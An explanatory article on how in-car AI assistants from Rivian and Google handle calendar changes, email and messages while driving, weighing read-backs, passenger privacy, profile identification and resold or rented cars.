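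Rivian has worked on both problems, but not for exactly this case. An update made its assistant use the driver's local time for questions such as "What's on my schedule this Friday?" It is unclear from the release notes which time zone's 7pm the assistant uses when a driver who has crossed into another zone asks for a change. Local time is a reasonable guess, but someone who arranged the meeting from Chicago may still be thinking in Chicago time.

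When a driver calls or messages a contact who shares a name with another, the October update shows a short list on the car's display instead of asking several spoken questions. The driver can read two names at a glance, and one who calls the wrong Tim will notice when he answers. Two calendar events with titles, times and guests take longer to read, and a driver who picks the wrong one gets no such warning.

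### Act, ask or wait

The assistant can change the calendar at once, read the change back first, or hold it until the driver has parked.

If the assistant acts immediately, it demands no further attention from the driver. This suits a private reminder, but it's a poor choice when the assistant has found two meetings the driver might mean and one of them has four guests.

A read-back works better if the driver has to choose. "The catch-up with Tim Okafor, or the design review?" takes about three seconds, and a reflexive "yes" doesn't answer it, so the software can tell the driver wasn't listening closely. After the driver chooses, the assistant can say "Catch-up to 7pm, Detroit time" and wait a moment before making the change. In a Rivian, pressing the left thumbwheel on the steering wheel stops a command, so a driver can interrupt without finding the right words or looking at the screen.

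If the driver doesn't answer, the assistant should assume something on the road needs their attention. It shouldn't repeat the question, but it can save the request and bring it up after the drive.

Holding the change lets the driver compare the two events properly, but waiting has its own cost, w. Adding it to the earlier formula for asking a question gives an expected loss of:

c + p × (1 − d) × L + w

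The table uses invented numbers. The assistant is wrong 20% of the time (p), and when it makes a mistake, the driver and four guests lose 15 minutes each, or 75 minutes in total (L).

| Response | Time for the check (c) | Mistakes caught (d) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | None | None | 15 minutes |
| Read back and ask | 10 seconds | 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| Hold until parked | 20 seconds | 95% | 1 minute 5 seconds, plus the cost of waiting |

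With these numbers, waiting until arrival to make the change is better if the delay wastes less than about three and a half minutes. A driver who will arrive an hour before the catch-up loses almost nothing by waiting. One who will arrive after it starts should make the change on the road, because otherwise Tim Okafor would be waiting for someone who isn't coming.

The calculation leaves out the risk of a crash. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres during a ten-second read-back, so the assistant should choose carefully when to start one. Rivian's hands-free driving system already times its attention warnings according to how complex the road and traffic are, according to the October notes. The assistant could use the same information to delay a question about Tim until the car is past a busy junction.

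### Who else is in the car

On a phone, usually only the user sees a private email, but when an assistant reads it through a car's speakers, everyone inside can hear it. If a manager giving a colleague a lift asks for a summary of unread messages, the assistant might mention that colleague's redundancy. The assistant would have done what the manager asked, but in terms of contextual integrity, the colleague became an additional recipient of the information by getting into the car.

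Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car* states that Gemini on Android Auto is available to anyone in the vehicle, including children. It warns parents that answers may be age-inappropriate, but not that a child could ask for a parent's email or overhear it.

Rivian has done a little more about this. Its assistant "now honors" a user's choice to hide certain calendar events, and does not display them or read them aloud. The wording suggests that an earlier version did not always do so. Since October, owners have also been able to choose which secondary calendars the assistant uses. Someone who shares the school run could leave out a team calendar with client names, but only in the phone app, before setting off.

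Passengers can also learn a lot from the screen. Leong (2026), in *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto*, gives the example of a driver who says, "Take me to my doctor's appointment." Gemini takes the address from the calendar and starts navigation, and the screen could then show a passenger the name of a fertility clinic. A driver who thinks of this in time can type in the address beforehand.

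Passengers' privacy is also at risk. Gemini's CarPlay conversations sync automatically to the driver's iPhone, so a passenger who asks about a medical symptom leaves the question in the driver's history. Rivian's optional memory feature learns preferences from conversations, and its support page doesn't explain whether the feature ignores what passengers say.

Scaringe's plans for outside agents would bring more private material into the car. In his example, a driver continues a conversation about what to cook for guests, started yesterday on another device. The same feature could just as easily bring a conversation about a divorce into the car.

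Rivian (2024) makes users responsible for ensuring that they have permission to use whatever they put into its AI services, and that it contains no "sensitive personal data or confidential information". These terms are older than the in-car assistant, but if they cover linked email, almost no driver could comply with them.

Many cars already detect a front-seat passenger for the airbag or seat-belt warning, and an assistant could use the same signal to protect the driver's privacy. When the seat is occupied, the assistant could give only the number of new messages and wait for the driver to ask for more. A heavy bag might trigger this by mistake, but the driver would lose only a few seconds.

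### Who is speaking

A driver profile stores one person's settings, usually including their linked accounts. Rivian's assistant clears its chat history and the visible conversation whenever someone switches profiles. Owners can also protect a profile with a four- to six-digit PIN. According to RivianTrackr's *Rivian Software Update 2026.15*, the car then opens the profile only if it detects the owner's digital or phone key, or if someone enters the PIN.

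This shows who is probably in the driver's seat, but not who gives each command. A couple may both carry keys, and once the profile is open, a teenager in the passenger seat can ask the assistant to move a meeting. According to the notes, a locked profile gives "limited access" to vehicle features, but it is unclear whether those include the calendar and email.

Rivian's list of repairs is the best public evidence on how reliable the profiles are. Rivian fixed one fault that let people open the garage door while the profile was locked, and another that kept the PIN screen from appearing if somebody had cancelled it earlier. In November, *Rivian Software Update 2026.41* (Castillo, 2026) listed a further improvement to how the car detects the driver's profile on entry. Rivian's notes give no error rates, so owners can't tell how often the car still opens the wrong profile.

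Voice recognition could check each command by comparing the speaker's voice with a stored sample. The maker has to decide how close the match must be. A stricter setting is less likely to accept the driver's brother but more likely to reject the driver because of a cold or an open window. A recording or a cloned voice might pass even a strict check.

Even a fairly accurate check would annoy people. Suppose it judges the speaker correctly 95% of the time, and passengers give 100 of 2,000 commands. It would refuse 95 of the passengers' commands and let five through. It would also refuse 95 of the driver's 1,900 commands, so half of its refusals would be mistakes. This may be acceptable before reading private email aloud, where the driver can repeat the request. It would be too annoying for controlling the radio, and too weak by itself for sending money or a contract.

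A passenger can also help by looking at the screen, comparing the two Tims and tapping the right event after the driver has agreed aloud. This is probably the safest way to make the change on the road. A system that locked the whole screen whenever the car moved would prevent this.

When a valet or friend drives the car, the simplest protection is a guest mode with no linked accounts. A separate driver profile can serve the same purpose if the owner remembers to switch to it. In cars with Google built-in, users can turn Gemini off in the settings, though Google asks them to park before doing so.

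### Borrowed, rented and resold cars

With Android Auto and CarPlay, the email account is linked to an app on the phone, so the car loses the connection when the driver leaves with the phone. The car may still keep the driver's contacts, because cars often copy them over Bluetooth. Rivian, for example, tells users to turn on "Sync Messages and Upload Contacts" for text messages.

Cars with Google built-in need more care because Google tells drivers to sign in to their personal account on the car's central display before using Gemini. If someone renting a car forgets to sign out, the next customer may be able to ask Gemini about the previous renter's email. A rental company could prevent this by clearing all accounts between customers.

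Rivian's arrangement is convenient for people who drive several Rivians, because their settings carry over to each one. But someone who lends a friend their Rivian may not expect the friend's calendar to become available in it. A driver's PIN applies to every Rivian they drive, so it's worth setting even if they keep their own car in a locked garage.

Selling the car doesn't end the permission the seller gave Rivian to access their Google account. The seller should disconnect the account in Rivian's app, remove their profile from the car and then revoke Rivian's access in their Google account. A seller who forgets can still revoke access from anywhere after the sale. This stops the car from fetching anything new, but it may not erase contacts or messages that the car has already stored.

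### Rules for a moving car

The two Tims suggest a rule for calendar changes, and similar rules would cover most other requests. These rules depend on how much checking an action needs and whether it can wait.

| Request | While moving | After parking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link an account or widen its permissions | Refuse | Show the full consent screen |
| Read email | Give the sender or the number of messages first, and more if the driver asks | Show the text |
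| Add a private reminder | Do it and report | Include it in the review list |
| Move an event with guests | Read it back first, or hold it if still unclear | Show the old and new times |
| Send a short message | Read all of it back, then send | Include it in the review list |
| Send a long message or an attachment | Save a draft | Let the user read and send it |
| Delete email or cancel a meeting | Mark it for later | Ask |

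The ban on linking accounts while driving is the easiest to defend, because the permission may last for years and it's hard to think of an emergency that requires granting it on the motorway. But the ban is hard to enforce, because Rivian's users link accounts on their phones, and a phone can't easily detect whether the driver or a passenger is holding it. On the car's own display, the software could block linking until the car is parked. "Parked" should mean that the car is in Park, since a driver at a red light will need their full attention again within seconds.

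When there are passengers, the cautious default is for the assistant to give only the number of messages, because even a sender's name can be revealing if it belongs to a recruiter. This limit will irritate people who drive alone, as most commuters do, so they should be able to turn it off. A car that detects an empty passenger seat could also relax it automatically.

The length limit on messages should depend on how long a driver can listen. If a full read-back is limited to ten seconds, the message can have about 25 words, which is enough for "I'm running 20 minutes late, please start without me." The assistant should use the driver's own words where possible. Rivian's assistant can help draft text messages, but a friendlier version has to be read back again and may take longer to read than the original.

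Deleting email can wait until after the drive. A driver clearing out an inbox by voice can't see what the messages contain, and a command like "delete the ones from the bank" may remove a fraud warning. Android Auto's new ability to star messages suits driving better, because the driver can mark what matters by voice and deal with it later at a desk.

When Gemini reschedules an appointment because of an email, the driver can't check the sender's address or notice that the text looks odd. A stranger could therefore use a convincing email to send the driver to the wrong place at the wrong time. To prevent this, the read-back should name the sender as well as the new time, and the assistant should hold the change if the sender has no connection to the event.

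On arrival, the assistant should show what it changed, what it sent and what it has held back. CarPlay's synced conversations provide part of this record, but a driver would have to read through twenty minutes of chat to find one moved meeting. A short list with the old and new times is quicker to check. It should appear on the phone rather than the car's display, where passengers can read it. If the driver ignores the list, the assistant should keep held messages as drafts rather than send them after a time limit.

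### Urgent messages and drivers who reach for the phone

A parent stuck in traffic while a child waits outside school can't wait until they have parked to send a message. These rules let the parent send a short one, though calling the school would be better because somebody can answer. The rules would not work for a driver who urgently needs to explain something complicated, such as which medicine an elderly father has already taken. That driver should call or pull over, and the assistant can help by finding a number and a safe place to stop.

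Refusals can also make driving more dangerous, because some drivers will pick up the phone and type a long email if the assistant won't send it. By the earlier rough calculation of crash risk, blocking a spoken request would do more harm than good if more than about 13% of the refused drivers typed instead. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is still a good reason not to refuse outright. The assistant can offer to save the draft and send a brief note now, such as "Full answer by six," which gives the driver most of what they wanted and leaves little to type.

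Someone who drives alone should be free to hear every word of their email. Drivers are adults who can decide for themselves how to use their own inbox, and this is a strong argument about privacy settings. It is weaker for long drafts in heavy traffic, because a distracted driver can endanger cyclists and other people who haven't agreed to the risk.

Read-backs may also become so tedious that people stop listening or turn them off. For calls and messages, Rivian replaced several spoken confirmations with an on-screen list, presumably because owners found the questions tiresome. An assistant can limit read-backs by asking only when a change affects other people or when a name matches more than one contact.

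Carmakers could check whether they have the balance right by counting how often drivers pick up a phone in the minute after the assistant refuses a request or asks a question. Many cars have a camera that watches the driver for signs of inattention, and it could be used for this. The car would need to keep only the count, not the video, and drivers should be able to decline.
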